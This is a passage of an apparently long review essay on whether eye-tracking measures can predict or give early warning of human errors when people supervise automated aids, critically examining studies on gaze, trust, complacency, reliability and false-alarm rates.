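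The result could also arise even if better looking did not improve judgments. Cho and colleagues did not separate fixation count and duration from the time people spent on each image. If badly aligned images have larger weights overall, they will produce higher gaze scores than well-aligned ones even when people look at both in the same way. If bad alignments are also easier to judge, higher scores will go with smaller errors whether or not looking helped. The displays with circles and arrows also changed the gaze scores, and may have changed accuracy independently.

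Cho and colleagues did not test whether their model could predict the errors of new people, and they measured gaze during the judgment itself. Their error score increases both when someone accepts a bad alignment and when someone wrongly doubts a good one, so it does not measure commission errors alone.

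## Can gaze give warning before the error is made?

When someone is following a fixed procedure, their eye movements can show a second or so in advance that they are about to forget a step. There is much weaker evidence that eye movements can give similar warning of errors with an automated aid. A few studies link gaze before an event to how quickly people respond or whether they notice it, but the most accurate models mostly use gaze recorded at the moment of decision.

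### Recognising and forecasting

Suppose an operator takes 8 seconds to close a valve after a false leak alert. A model that can predict the error from the first 3 seconds of gaze leaves 5 seconds for a warning, while one that needs all 8 seconds can recognise the error but not prevent it. Five seconds is enough time to remind the operator to look at the flow reading, but probably not enough for a full check unless the warning also blocks the valve.

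High accuracy can mean little for early warning if a model relies on the last moment of gaze data. Ghahremani, Niknam and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Eye-Tracking Dynamics for Predicting Human Error in Virtual Reality*, recorded one participant's eyes as she solved over 17,000 multiplication problems across 18 months. Their best model distinguished problems she answered correctly from those she left unanswered after 15 seconds with 87% accuracy. The baseline was about 59%, judging by the published results. But the model used only the final quarter-second of each recording, so it may mostly have detected whether she was about to respond.

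Wrong answers were much harder to identify. When the models had to distinguish all three outcomes, the most accurate one found only 10% of the wrong answers. Many were slips, such as 468 instead of 668, and Ghahremani and colleagues suggest that the participant gave them confidently. People who confidently accept an aid's advice might likewise look the same whether the advice is right or wrong, but the evidence for this is weak because it comes from one person doing arithmetic without an aid.

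### Does the look or the decision come first?

A person may accept wrong advice because they looked too little at the source data, or they may look too little because they have already decided to accept the advice. In the first case, a prompt to look could prevent the error. In the second, a prompt may only produce a token glance.

Gaze can shift towards an option shortly before a person selects it. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), 30 people made 1,800 choices in total, each time picking the better of two AI-generated images. There was no right answer and no aid, so nobody could make a commission error. Each choice took 11 seconds on average. People divided their gaze about equally between the images until about one second before they pressed the key, then began to look more at the one they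 were about to choose. By the time they pressed the key, they were looking at that image about 80% of the time.

The image a person looked at last predicted the choice with 76% accuracy. The other gaze features alone reached 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that gaze favours the chosen image throughout the trial, not only at the end. However, the 68% figure is based on total viewing times that apparently still include the last second.

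The last second could explain the whole difference in viewing time. People looked at the chosen image for an average of 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13, a difference of 0.17 seconds. If the share of gaze on the chosen image rises steadily from 50% to 80% during the last second, and people look at nothing else, the chosen image gets 0.65 seconds and the other 0.35, a difference of 0.30 seconds. To show that gaze forecasts the choice, the researchers would have to remove the last second of data and test the model again.

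Gaze may also influence the choice, and Papadopoulos and colleagues cite evidence that it does. It is hard to tell just by watching people whether their gaze is influencing their choice or their choice is influencing their gaze. An experimenter would have to change where people look, for example by prompting a random half of them to read the flow value, and see whether that half makes fewer errors.

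People who look more sometimes perform worse. In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), 25 military students did a simulated intelligence task, and those who looked longer and more often at critical areas tended to do worse. *Visual attention during post-handover bedside observation of critically ill patients* cites a simulated hospital safety check in which people who returned more often to the relevant areas were more likely to miss errors. Perhaps people look again when they are struggling. A system that warned only when people looked too little would miss them.

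### Predicting a forgotten step

*A Real-Time Eye Tracking System for Predicting and Preventing Postcompletion Errors* (Ratwani and Trafton, 2011) is the best demonstration of a live warning. A postcompletion error is forgetting a final step after achieving the main goal, such as leaving the original in a photocopier. Students in the study filled orders for ships in a fixed sequence. A window then showed that the order had gone through, but they still had to click a button to complete the contract. Arithmetic problems interrupted half of the orders, and these interruptions made the students much more likely to forget the button.

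The model came from an earlier study. It estimates the probability of an error mainly from whether the person has fixated the final button since the previous step and how many fixations they have made in total. More fixations mean that more time has passed and the memory of the step has probably faded. Ratwani and Trafton set the warning threshold at an estimated probability of 75%. With the published weights, the estimate reaches this threshold after two fixations if the person hasn't looked at the button, and after 11 if they have.

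They tested the model with an ROC analysis, which plots the share of errors caught against the share of false alarms at every threshold. The AUC is the area under this curve. They then applied the same weights and threshold to new people doing a different task, filling orders for stocks.

| Result | Ship orders | Stock orders |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the model caught | 15 of 18 | 25 of 27 |
| False alarms on correct steps | 11 of 208 | 37 of 365 |
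| AUC | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Share of warnings that were right | 58% | 40% |
| Accuracy (majority-class baseline) | 94% (92%) | 90% (93%) |

These AUCs are excellent, and the second is especially convincing because both the people and the task were new. But in the stock task, most warnings were false, and the model would have been more accurate if it had never predicted an error.

In a third experiment, the model ran live. When the estimated probability reached 75%, a red arrow pointed to the final button. The 15 students with this system forgot the button on 1.7% of orders, compared with 9.4% for 15 students without it. The arrow appeared on only 13.9% of orders. Arrows shown at random on that many orders would have prevented at most about 14% of the errors, but errors fell by 82%, so the eye movements must have triggered the arrows at roughly the right times.

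No automated aid gave advice in these experiments, and the fixed procedure made prediction much easier because it always gave the system the next correct action, when it was due and which button the person needed to look at. That information isn't available when an aid fails to flag a leak. If a system had the correct diagnosis, it could display it instead of tracking the operator's gaze.

The warning also came only about 0.5 to 2 seconds before the error. This is enough time to remind someone to click a button, but not for them to investigate a fault. Ratwani and Trafton doubt that the model would work for other procedural errors, such as repeating a step, because these don't come from forgetting a goal in the same way.

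### Do signs of disengagement precede missed events?

A supervisor's attention might fade gradually, which would leave more time for a warning. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* tested this with 12 people who supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. Every 8 to 92 seconds, the autopilot changed the altitude, speed, heading or flaps for 3 seconds. Participants had to notice each change and judge whether it followed a rule.

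After longer waits, people responded more slowly and had moved their eyes less beforehand, with fewer and slightly longer fixations. These effects were small. If the researchers measured time in seconds in their models, people took about a quarter of a second longer to respond after the longest wait than after the shortest, and made about 10% fewer eye movements.

From the first to the last of ten blocks of the task, people blinked about 60% more often and for longer each time, which usually indicates lower alertness. But they did not become measurably slower or less accurate, so these changes in blinking would have been a poor reason to warn them.

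The researchers then used eye measures from the 6 seconds before each change to forecast whether the response would be fast or slow. The best model was only slightly better than chance, with 56% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing, and the AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.58. The researchers also removed trials without a response, about 10% of the total. Those trials would have included the missed events, so the experiment can't show whether disengagement preceded them.

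Pupil size doesn't look like an easy solution either. In *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, people watched for targets for 30 minutes, and pupil size just before a target was practically unrelated to response time (r = −.009 over about 4,100 responses). Yamashita, Terashima and colleagues (2024), in *Pupil Trend Reflects Suboptimal Alertness Maintenance over 10 s*, link slower changes in pupil size to alertness, but they describe their study as exploratory.

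Some driving research comes closer to forecasting omission errors. In *Silent failure detection in partial automation as a function of visual attentiveness*, Schwarz and Gaspar used simulated glance patterns to predict how soon drivers would look ahead when automation failed silently. The actual times fell within the predicted ranges, though this is a weak test if the ranges are wide. The three drivers who took longest to look ahead collided with the hazard.

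Gaze may predict detection only when people can anticipate the event. In *How do drivers mitigate the effects of naturalistic visual complexity?*, which involved no automated aid, people were more likely to detect a change in another road user's behaviour if they had looked more at that road user one or two seconds earlier. For changes in objects' properties, gaze increased mostly in the second after the change, and only when people detected it. The extra looking that Bruder and Hasse found shortly before detected failures may likewise depend on whether people could tell something was about to happen.

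### Warning people about what they haven't seen

A system can also combine gaze with instrument readings. In *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, Schwerd and Schulte compared each instrument's current value with its value when the pilot last fixated it. They converted this difference, d, into a score of 1 − e^(−d/c), where c is a difference large enough to matter. If c is 30 knots and the speed has changed by 30 knots since the pilot last looked, the score is 0.63. When a score stayed above 0.6 for a few seconds, the system gave a spoken alert such as "speed".

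On Thursday, such a system could detect that the operator hadn't looked at the flow reading since it dropped, without having to detect the leak itself. However, it couldn't help if the leak affected no reading, or if the operator looked at the reading without understanding it.

Ten pilots flew a simulator without these alerts and then with them. Without alerts, pilots with higher average scores made larger altitude errors (r = .88) and speed errors (r = .75). Part of this correlation arises because a gust that pushes the aircraft off its altitude increases both the score and the error until the pilot looks. With alerts, pilots took an average of 1.2 seconds to look at a new warning light, compared with 4.0 seconds without them, mainly because the very long delays disappeared. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since the flight with alerts always came second.

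The alerts also sounded when nothing was wrong, and some pilots lost trust in them after a few false alarms. Schwerd and Schulte suspect that this loss of trust made pilots ignore the alerts about their route.

### Why most warnings would be false

False warnings are hard to avoid when errors are rare. Suppose an aid gives wrong advice on 5% of decisions and people follow 40% of that advice, so 2% of all decisions are commission errors. Also suppose a gaze model detects 80% of these errors (its sensitivity) and gives no warning on 75% of the other decisions (its specificity).

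In 10,000 decisions with 200 errors, the model warns of 160 of the errors. It also gives warnings for 2,450 of the 9,800 correct decisions, so only 160 of its 2,610 warnings, or about 6%, are correct. This share would be much higher if errors were common.

| Share of decisions that are errors | Correct warnings per 10,000 decisions | False warnings per 10,000 decisions | Share of warnings that are correct |
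|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 2,498 | 0.3% |
| 2% | 160 | 2,450 | 6% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 2,000 | 44% |
| 43% | 3,440 | 1,425 | 71% |

The last row uses the error rate for the wrong diagnosis in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment. A model tested only on such critical trials could seem ready for use but produce mostly false warnings in a real plant. At an error rate of 2%, its specificity would have to rise from 75% to about 98.4% for half of its warnings to be correct.

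The assumed model is already good, with an AUC of about 0.86 if its scores follow bell curves of equal width. If a model had the same specificity but an AUC of 0.58, the best value in the autopilot experiment, only about 3% of its warnings would be correct, compared with 2% of random warnings.

Warnings that are correct only 6% of the time can still be worthwhile if checks are quick. If each warning leads to a one-minute check, the operator spends about 16 minutes per error caught, far less than the 500 minutes of work lost in a needless shutdown. Checking every decision would take 50 minutes per error. But this assumes that operators still check properly after a long run of false warnings. They may also check less on their own if they start to take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong.

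### Which error is easier to forecast?

The evidence that gaze can give early warning is slightly stronger for omission errors than for commission errors. Omission errors can result from attention that has already drifted away, and several studies found differences in gaze before the event. However, none shows that a model can reliably predict which events new people will miss.

Evidence on whether people's checking before the wrong advice predicts commission errors is mixed, and it comes from clicks rather than gaze. In one of the 2008 AutoCAMS experiments, earlier checking differed greatly between people who went on to make the error and those who did not, but Manzey and colleagues found no such difference in 2012. Cao and colleagues assessed gaze early enough to give a warning, but they estimated reliance, not errors.

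Commission errors may still be easier to prevent, because a system could prompt the person for any missing check before accepting the decision, without having to predict an error.

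## Which people look less, and are they the ones who err?

Within a single session, people who look at or open less of the source data sometimes make more errors. But little is known about whether the same people would look less a month later or with another aid. Some personality and ability test scores are linked to where people look, but the samples are small. One published claim, that students who doubt themselves are more easily misled by AI, goes well beyond the study cited for it.

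### Between people and within a person

Careful people may look at source data longer in general, while everyone looks longer at hard cases. Both are true in the invented data below. Three operators each receive 20 pieces of wrong advice, ten easy to refute and ten hard. Each cell gives the average time looking at the source data and the number of commission errors.

| Operator | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
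|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 seconds, 1 error | 10 seconds, 3 errors | 8 seconds, 4 errors |
| Average | 4 seconds, 2 errors | 8 seconds, 5 errors | 6 seconds, 7 errors |
| Hasty | 2 seconds, 4 errors | 6 seconds, 7 errors | 4 seconds, 11 errors |

Operators who look longer on average err less, with an error rate about 9 percentage points lower for each extra second. But every operator errs more on the cases they look at longer, and their error rate rises by about 7 points with each extra second. Pooling all 60 cases would show almost no relationship between looking time and errors, because people looked for an average of 6.1 seconds when they erred and 5.9 seconds when they didn't.

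A live warning system that ignored this difference might warn after every short look. It would then warn the hasty operator on easy cases, where the error rate is 40%, but not the average operator on hard cases, where it is 50%. Difficulty causes both the longer looks and the extra errors on hard cases, so looking longer is not what causes those errors.

An analyst can separate differences between people from changes within a person by using two predictors, each person's average looking time and how far each look is above or below that average. This requires several outcomes per person, which a first-failure experiment can't provide, and a record of which person produced each trial. Cao and Huang's correlation between gaze and agreement, for example, doesn't account for who produced each trial, so it mixes differences between people with changes within a person.

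### Is checking a stable habit?

Gaze metrics can identify people who check little only if those people do so consistently. Researchers measure this consistency as reliability, comparing people's scores between two halves of a session (split-half reliability) or between two separate occasions (test-retest reliability). A value near 1 means that people keep their rank, and a value near 0 means that the ranking is mostly chance.

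Some eye-movement habits are very consistent. In *Openness to experience predicts eye movement behavior during scene viewing*, 121 people looked freely at pictures, and the split-half reliability of their fixation durations was .98. Where people look seems less stable. *Individual differences in looking at persons in scenes* reports test-retest correlations of .54 to .78 for the share of time people spent looking at features such as arms or mouths.

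Recker and Poth (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of eye tracking measures in a computerized Trail Making Test*, found a similar contrast in a task where people click on numbers and letters in order. They retested 31 people after three days and 34 others after 10 to 30 days. Reliability was excellent (above .80) for fixation duration but poor (below .40) for the number of fixations that guided the hand to its next target. The targets were in the same places both times, so reliability across different displays might be lower.

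None of these tasks involved an automated aid. Checking is a matter of where people look, so the middling values are probably a better guide to it than the .98, but that's a guess. The German Aerospace Center's experiments could have provided a direct answer. *Towards a model of human monitoring performance* (Bruder, Hasse and Grasshoff) reanalyses data from 90 applicants, apparently the same people as in Hasse and colleagues' traffic simulation. The applicants monitored four scenarios, but the paper doesn't report whether those who looked most at the relevant areas in one scenario also did so in the next. *On the Development of the Eye Movement Conflict Detection Test* (Gayraud, Eißfeldt and colleagues, 2017) reports adequate reliability for how many aircraft conflicts 251 applicants detected and how long they took, but not for their gaze.

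The AutoCAMS click logs provide some indirect evidence. In the 2008 experiment, people who followed the wrong diagnosis had already opened fewer readings on the previous nine faults, which suggests that checking was fairly consistent within that session. In 2012, however, students checked so thoroughly that they differed little. Recker and Poth describe this as a general problem, since researchers often design tasks to produce strong effects in everyone, and such tasks can be bad at distinguishing individuals. Checking also changes with experience, for instance after people see the aid fail.

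Low reliability limits how well gaze can predict errors. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the gaze and error measures' reliabilities. The error measure is also unreliable. Suppose half of all operators would miss a certain failure 30% of the time, and the other half 70% of the time. With one failure per person, the outcome has a reliability of only .16, which is the variance between people's true rates (0.04) divided by the total variance of the outcome (0.25).

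Even a perfect measure of who is error-prone would then correlate at only .40 with the observed errors, with an AUC of 0.70. If the gaze measure had a reliability of .50, the expected correlation would be at most .28, and an experiment with 40 people would fail to detect a correlation that small more than half the time. Weak correlations between gaze and errors in first-failure experiments are therefore compatible with large differences in how error-prone people are.

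### Asking people how much they monitor

Researchers have also tried to identify complacent people with questionnaires that measure complacency potential, a person's general tendency to monitor automation too little. The standard scale, from 1993, mostly covers trust in particular technologies, such as whether people feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller.

Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new items and tested them on 475 people recruited online. The items formed two nearly unrelated scales (r = .14), one about using automation to reduce workload and one about monitoring, such as whether constantly monitoring an automated system is a waste of time.

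Merritt and colleagues validated the scales by asking participants to imagine being very busy and rate how often they would monitor automation in situations such as riding in a self-driving car. People with more complacent answers on the monitoring scale said they would monitor less (r = −.38). If two people are picked at random, the one with the more complacent answers would intend to monitor less about 62% of the time. The older scale was practically unrelated to intended monitoring (−.08), and a general propensity to trust machines was only weakly related (−.15). All the older questionnaires together explained 6% of the variation in intended monitoring. Adding the two new scales raised this to 16%, almost entirely because of the monitoring scale.

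However, the two sets of questions are very similar. Someone who thinks automation rarely needs watching will naturally say they would rarely watch it. Merritt and colleagues did not measure gaze, clicks or errors, and they recommend eye-tracking studies as the next step. Their description of the result is also confusing. In one place, they write that people with higher monitoring scores were less complacent, but the wording and scoring of the items imply the opposite.

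Bruder and colleagues did compare gaze with a complacency questionnaire, although it was a different, German one. The 30 applicants who looked most at the relevant areas did not differ from the 30 who looked least in their attitudes to technology, including trust and scepticism. This counts somewhat against the idea that trusting people look less, but the applicants had little opportunity to show complacency because their task was to learn the automation's rules by watching it.

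The two groups did differ in personality. Applicants who looked more at the relevant areas were more conscientious (d ≈ 0.9) and less tolerant of ambiguity (d ≈ 0.8). Both figures are estimates from the reported test statistics, and comparing only the two extreme groups makes the differences look larger than they are across all applicants.

### Attention, memory and experience

The applicants had also taken ability tests, and Bruder and colleagues compared their scores with the share of fixations on relevant areas. The comparison left out the easiest and hardest of the four scenarios, which were too easy and too hard to distinguish between applicants.

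| Ability test | Correlation with gaze, scenario 2 | Correlation with gaze, scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual mental arithmetic (attention) | .36 | .54 |
| Mental concentration (attention) | .25 | .42 |
| Visual memory | .27 | .21 |
| Memory for spoken clearances | .20 | .18 |

Bruder and colleagues conclude that monitoring is related to attention but not substantially to memory. The attention correlations are larger on average, but the contrast is less clear than they suggest. They report a correlation of .27 as not statistically significant, though it would be significant with 90 people. Unless they corrected for multiple tests, the reported significance levels fit a sample of only about 37 to 50 people. In a sample that small, the difference between the attention and memory correlations could easily be due to chance. The memory tests also may not be good measures of working memory, the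 ability to hold information in mind while using it.

Ability tests did not consistently predict how well the same applicants controlled the traffic by hand afterwards. So even if people with better attention look more at the right areas, this experiment doesn't show that they cope better when they have to take over.

Experience makes gaze harder to interpret. Expert radiologists and pilots can often look less, so ranking people by total looking time might put some of the best near the bottom. The share of needed areas that people fixate is a fairer measure, but only if experts and beginners need to look at the same areas.

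### Were less confident students easier to mislead?

Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis (2025) write in *GazeCopilot* that an earlier study used gaze to find that students with low self-efficacy (belief in their ability to succeed at a task) were more susceptible to misleading AI output. If this is true, it would be a rare case of eye tracking linking a personal trait to something like commission errors.

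For *The Widening Gap* (2024), Prather, Reeves and colleagues watched 21 beginners write a short program that had to report whether a user had entered more positive or more negative numbers. The students could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type. The researchers replayed each student's gaze over a recording of the screen while labelling the student's difficulties.

Only two students were labelled as misled by the AI. One accepted a line from Copilot that added up the numbers instead of counting them. The other accepted a suggestion to create separate variables, which led the student to assume that users would always enter four numbers. Both had read the problem description before accepting the suggestion, and they eventually solved the problem.

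The claim about self-efficacy appears to come from a correlation of .55 between the total number of difficulties students had and the number of negative remarks they made about their own ability. Most of these difficulties did not involve misleading suggestions. The difficulties may also have caused the remarks, since one student said "I am a failure" after getting stuck. Students filled in a self-efficacy questionnaire a week later, but Prather and colleagues list no moderate or strong correlation between its scores and the difficulties. None of the correlations they list includes a gaze measure.

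Their other evidence on who relies too much on AI is also weaker than it looks. They report that students with difficulties accepted 34.1% of Copilot's suggestions, compared with 24.5% for the others. The data for individual students match these averages only if the one student who never finished, and who had five difficulties, is counted as having none. With that student in the right group, the averages are 32.5% and 25.1%, a gap that could well be due to chance (p ≈ .13). Many of the accepted suggestions were also correct, so students who accepted more didn't necessarily make more commission errors.

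The individual cases are more informative about gaze. One student repeatedly went back to the problem description but kept writing a program about odd and even numbers, and Copilot supplied code for that problem. Another looked back and forth between ChatGPT's code and their own, but put the pieces in the wrong places. Students who finished quickly sometimes only glanced at a suggestion before rejecting it. A system that identified at-risk students by how little they looked might therefore have picked the wrong students.

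### Could a gaze test select pilots and controllers?

The German Aerospace Center tests applicants for pilot and controller training, and its researchers have long wanted to select people who will monitor automation well. In *Future Ability Requirements for Human Operators in Aviation*, Hasse, Bruder and colleagues (2009) said they aimed to distinguish good monitors from bad ones. The argument for tracking gaze is that conventional tests record only answers and response times, which reveal little about where an applicant was looking.

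Suppose 20% of applicants would become poor monitors, and an employer uses such a test to reject the 20% with the lowest gaze scores. If the employer rejected applicants at random, 20% of those rejected would be poor monitors. In Hasse and colleagues' experiment, gaze correlated with later manual control at .21 to .33. If gaze predicted monitoring skill equally well, 29% to 35% of the rejected applicants would be poor monitors, assuming bell-shaped distributions. For half of them to be poor monitors, the correlation would have to be about .60.

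To reach .60, a gaze score would need a reliability of at least .73 if people's true looking habits correlated at .70 with their monitoring skill. A weaker test could still be useful when there are many more suitable applicants than places, because wrongly rejecting some of them does the employer little harm, although those applicants lose a career.

Another problem is that the existing correlations relate gaze to manual control, not to missed failures. Bruder and Hasse's later experiment did include failures, but it is unclear how useful their 75.6% figure is. To justify selecting applicants by gaze, researchers would have to test them, hire them regardless of their scores, and later compare those scores with how often they miss failures.

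Researchers also haven't settled what the test should score. Hasse and Bruder single out anticipation as one of the two most important phases of monitoring in *Eye-Tracking measurements and their link to a normative model of monitoring behaviour*, but Hasse and colleagues found it hard to define when people should be anticipating an operation. Without a fixed scoring rule, researchers can easily find some gaze measure that happens to work in a particular sample.

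Applicants might also change where they look once a job depends on it. Those in the experiments knew their results would not affect their selection. In a real test, applicants could learn which areas are scored and look at them without understanding what they see. Bruder and colleagues found that gaze was more closely linked to good manual control among less conscientious applicants. One possible reason is that conscientious people look where they are supposed to whether or not they have understood the system. If so, a gaze test would work least well for the applicants who try hardest to meet its requirements.

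In 2017, Gayraud and colleagues wrote that no cognitive selection test used eye movements to measure performance. In *Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a more recent work from the same institute, Barzantny (2024) examines eye tracking for training controllers. Training is a less demanding use than selection, because an instructor can show trainees which display they never looked at without ranking them against others.

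## Does gaze add anything to self-reported trust and decision time?

None of the studies discussed so far fully tested whether gaze adds anything to self-reported trust and decision time. Sun and colleagues came closest, and in their data gaze did not consistently improve predictions that already used people's background and general willingness to trust technology. Other research shows that people who trust an aid more tend to look less at what it is doing. Gaze can therefore partly replace a trust rating, but that doesn't mean it predicts errors better than the rating does.

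Whether gaze adds anything matters because trust ratings and decision times are easier to collect. A trust rating takes one question, and the computer that displays the advice can also log decision times. Researchers have to buy and calibrate eye trackers, which don't work well for everyone.

### How the test works

A gaze metric has incremental validity if adding it to the measures already available improves prediction. To test this, a researcher builds one model that predicts errors from trust and decision time, and another that also uses gaze. The researcher then compares how accurately the two models predict errors for people whose data was not used to build either one.

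The comparison can use AUC or log-loss. Log-loss penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If an operator accepts a false alert, a model that put the risk of this error at 40% gets a penalty of 0.92, and one that put it at 70% gets 0.36. If the operator rejects the alert, the penalties are 0.51 and 1.20. The better model has the lower average penalty. Unlike log-loss, AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so it doesn't show when all the probabilities are too high.

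How much gaze adds depends on its overlap with the other measures. Suppose a score that combines trust and decision time separates errors from correct decisions with a Cohen's d of 0.8, and a gaze metric does so with a d of 0.5. Let r be the correlation between the score and the gaze metric among cases with the same outcome. If everything follows bell curves of equal width, the best combination of the two has a d given by

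d² = (0.8² + 0.5² − 2 × r × 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 − r²)

The score has an AUC of 0.71 alone, and gaze has an AUC of 0.64 alone.

| Correlation (r) | Combined d | Combined AUC | Gain from adding gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

With a correlation of 0.6, gaze predicts errors on its own but adds nothing to the score. Even with no overlap, a medium-sized gaze effect raises the AUC by only 0.03. A small gain therefore doesn't show that gaze is unrelated to errors.

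### Dwell time and decision time

Dwell time depends partly on decision time, because operators can't look at a reading for longer than the decision lasts. Suppose operators take 10 seconds when they reject a false alert and 6 seconds when they accept it, and always spend half of that time looking at the source data. Their dwell times would be 5 and 3 seconds, and would predict the error no better than decision time does.

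The share of decision time spent on the source data is a fairer measure. In this example it is 50% in both cases, which correctly indicates that gaze adds nothing. If both decisions took 10 seconds and operators who accepted the alert spent only 2 of them on the source data, the shares would be 50% and 20%. Gaze would then distinguish the two cases when decision time could not.

The share isn't fully independent of decision time either. If reading the flow value takes 1 second and the operator spends the rest of the time thinking, the share is 25% for a 4-second decision and 10% for a 10-second one. A low share might therefore come from careful thought, so a model should still include decision time as well.

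Once decision time is in the model, it may not matter much whether gaze is measured as dwell time or as the share of decision time spent looking. Log dwell time equals log share plus log decision time, so an ordinary regression that includes log decision time makes exactly the same predictions with log dwell time as with log share. People who never looked need a separate yes-or-no predictor, because zero has no logarithm.

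People may take longer to decide because they have noticed something wrong. This probably explains why students in the 2012 AutoCAMS experiment who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading. Decision time could therefore be a strong predictor but useless for a warning, since it is known only once the decision is made. For early warning, both models should use only data from, say, the first 3 seconds. At that point, the elapsed time shows only that the person hasn't decided yet, so gaze has a better chance of improving the prediction.

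### How closely gaze follows trust

Researchers often use gaze to measure trust rather than to predict errors. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review by Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), the usual measures are how often and for how long people look at the area that shows the automation's process, task or results, with more looking taken to mean less trust. Kohn and colleagues cite Hergeth's suggestion that gaze measures trust more directly than many other behaviours do, but they report inconsistent results for measures based on where the eyes jump and in what pattern.

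Driving research supports the link between trust and gaze. *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity* (Walker et al., 2019) combined gaze with a measure of sweating to assess drivers' trust in automated vehicles. Drivers who reported more trust monitored the road less. The road is the source data here because drivers have to look at it to check whether the car is steering and braking correctly.

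The link between trust and gaze may hold only for one kind of trust. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, pooled three experiments and distinguished trust in how well automation performs, in how it works, and in the purpose it was built for. People who rated its performance as more trustworthy looked less at the task it was handling, but the other two kinds of trust showed no such correlation. This makes sense because someone who doubts that an aid will get the answer right has a reason to check it. But with only three experiments, the analysis may have missed weaker links with the other two kinds of trust.

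What gaze indicates also depends on the area of interest. Cao and Huang measured gaze on the AI's suggestion instead of on the source data, and found that participants who looked at the suggestion more reported relying on it more. Their gaze was almost unrelated to their trust, so treating all looking as distrust would have been a mistake in this study.

Workload can also weaken the link between gaze and trust. Kohn and colleagues note that people may rely on automation because they are busy, not because they trust it, and that people with too little to do may check it routinely. Gaze could add most in these situations. If a busy operator distrusts the aid but has no time to check it, the low trust rating would look reassuring, but the gaze record would show no check. The opposite can also occur, as in the 2012 AutoCAMS experiment, where trust recovered after an early failure while checking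 stayed high.

### Why following trust isn't enough

If gaze measured trust perfectly, it would add nothing to a trust rating. A high correlation between gaze and trust ratings would support replacing questionnaires with an eye tracker, but gaze can improve on a rating only if it also reflects something other than trust.

Trust seems to be a weak guide to what people do. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence, meaning how much people use the automation. On average, the correlation across people was "quite low". In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as dependence. These results concern dependence in general, most of which is on correct advice, but they suggest that trust ratings leave much of the variation in commission errors unexplained,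 and other measures might predict some of it.

A link between gaze and trust is very weak evidence about errors. Suppose trust correlates at −.4 with looking at the source data and at .2 with commission errors. If gaze were related to errors only through trust, its correlation with errors would be −.4 × .2, or −.08, which is practically useless. But the two assumed correlations are compatible with any correlation between gaze and errors from −.98 to .82, and only a study that records errors can narrow that range.

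The timing of trust ratings can make gaze look more useful than it is. If people rate their trust once per session, the rating is the same for all their decisions, so it can't help identify which of those decisions are wrong. Gaze varies between decisions, so it could easily predict errors better than that single rating. A fairer comparison would use a rating taken just before each decision, although asking repeatedly might remind people to check the aid. Gaze could still be worth recording where asking that often is impractical, even if it added nothing to the repeated ratings.

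### Where people looked and what they remembered

Researchers have compared gaze more directly with people's reports of their situation awareness, or how well they know what is going on around them. In the freeze-probe method, an experimenter stops the task, blanks the display and asks about its state. de Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, tested whether gaze or freeze-probe answers were more closely related to performance.

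Their 86 students watched six dials with randomly moving pointers in seven videos of 90 seconds each. The students had to press the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a marked threshold. After each video, the screen went blank and they drew on paper where each pointer had been. De Winter and colleagues then calculated three scores for each student:

- performance, the share of crossings for which the student pressed the space bar within half a second of the crossing
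- visual sampling, the share of crossings for which the student fixated the right dial within half a second of the crossing
- the freeze-probe score, the share of 42 dials for which the student drew the pointer on the correct side of the threshold

Visual sampling correlated with performance at .78, and the freeze-probe score at only .20. Visual sampling therefore explains about 61% of the variation in performance between students, and the freeze-probe score explains 4%. A model using both must explain at least 61% in the same data, so gaze adds at least 57 percentage points to what the students' probe answers explain.

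This large gain doesn't carry over to errors with automated aids, because the task had no aid and the freeze-probe score measures neither trust nor decision time. The task also favored gaze, since a student generally has to look at a dial to notice how its pointer moves, and half of the one-second window came after the crossing. De Winter and colleagues call for research on whether such gaze measures predict future performance rather than performance at the same moment.

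The freeze-probe score was also very noisy. It averaged 57.7%, where guessing would give 50%, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7.6 points on 42 two-choice questions. By this rough calculation, only about a fifth of the variation in scores reflects real differences between students. Even if students' true memory of the dials completely determined their performance, the score would correlate with performance at only about .46. The visual sampling score had a large advantage regardless of what it measured, because it was based on roughly 600 crossings per student.

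For individual crossings, the correlation between looking and responding was much lower, at .31.

| | Didn't look at the dial | Looked at the dial |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed the space bar | 5,208 (28.4%) | 20,839 (60.8%) |
| Didn't press | 13,135 (71.6%) | 13,445 (39.2%) |

Predicting a miss whenever a student didn't look gives an AUC of about 0.65 and an accuracy of 65%, compared with a baseline of 51%. In about half of the misses, the student had looked at the dial. De Winter and colleagues acknowledge that there were too many false positives and misses for live feedback. The rise from .31 to .78 comes largely from averaging over hundreds of crossings, which cancels out much of the chance variation. A gaze metric can therefore rank people well even if it is mediocre at predicting what they will do next.

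De Winter and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Durso and colleagues with 89 participants, in which freeze-probe scores also did not improve predictions of air traffic control performance enough to be added to a model that already contained cognitive and other tests. Gaze metrics could fail in the same way if people with better attention both look more at the right places and make fewer errors.

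### Fact-checking with right and wrong advice

In Sun and colleagues' study, 54 participants each judged 12 claims as true or false after reading supporting evidence. Four claims came without AI advice, four with correct advice and four with incorrect advice. After each claim, participants rated their confidence and mental effort from 1 to 7.

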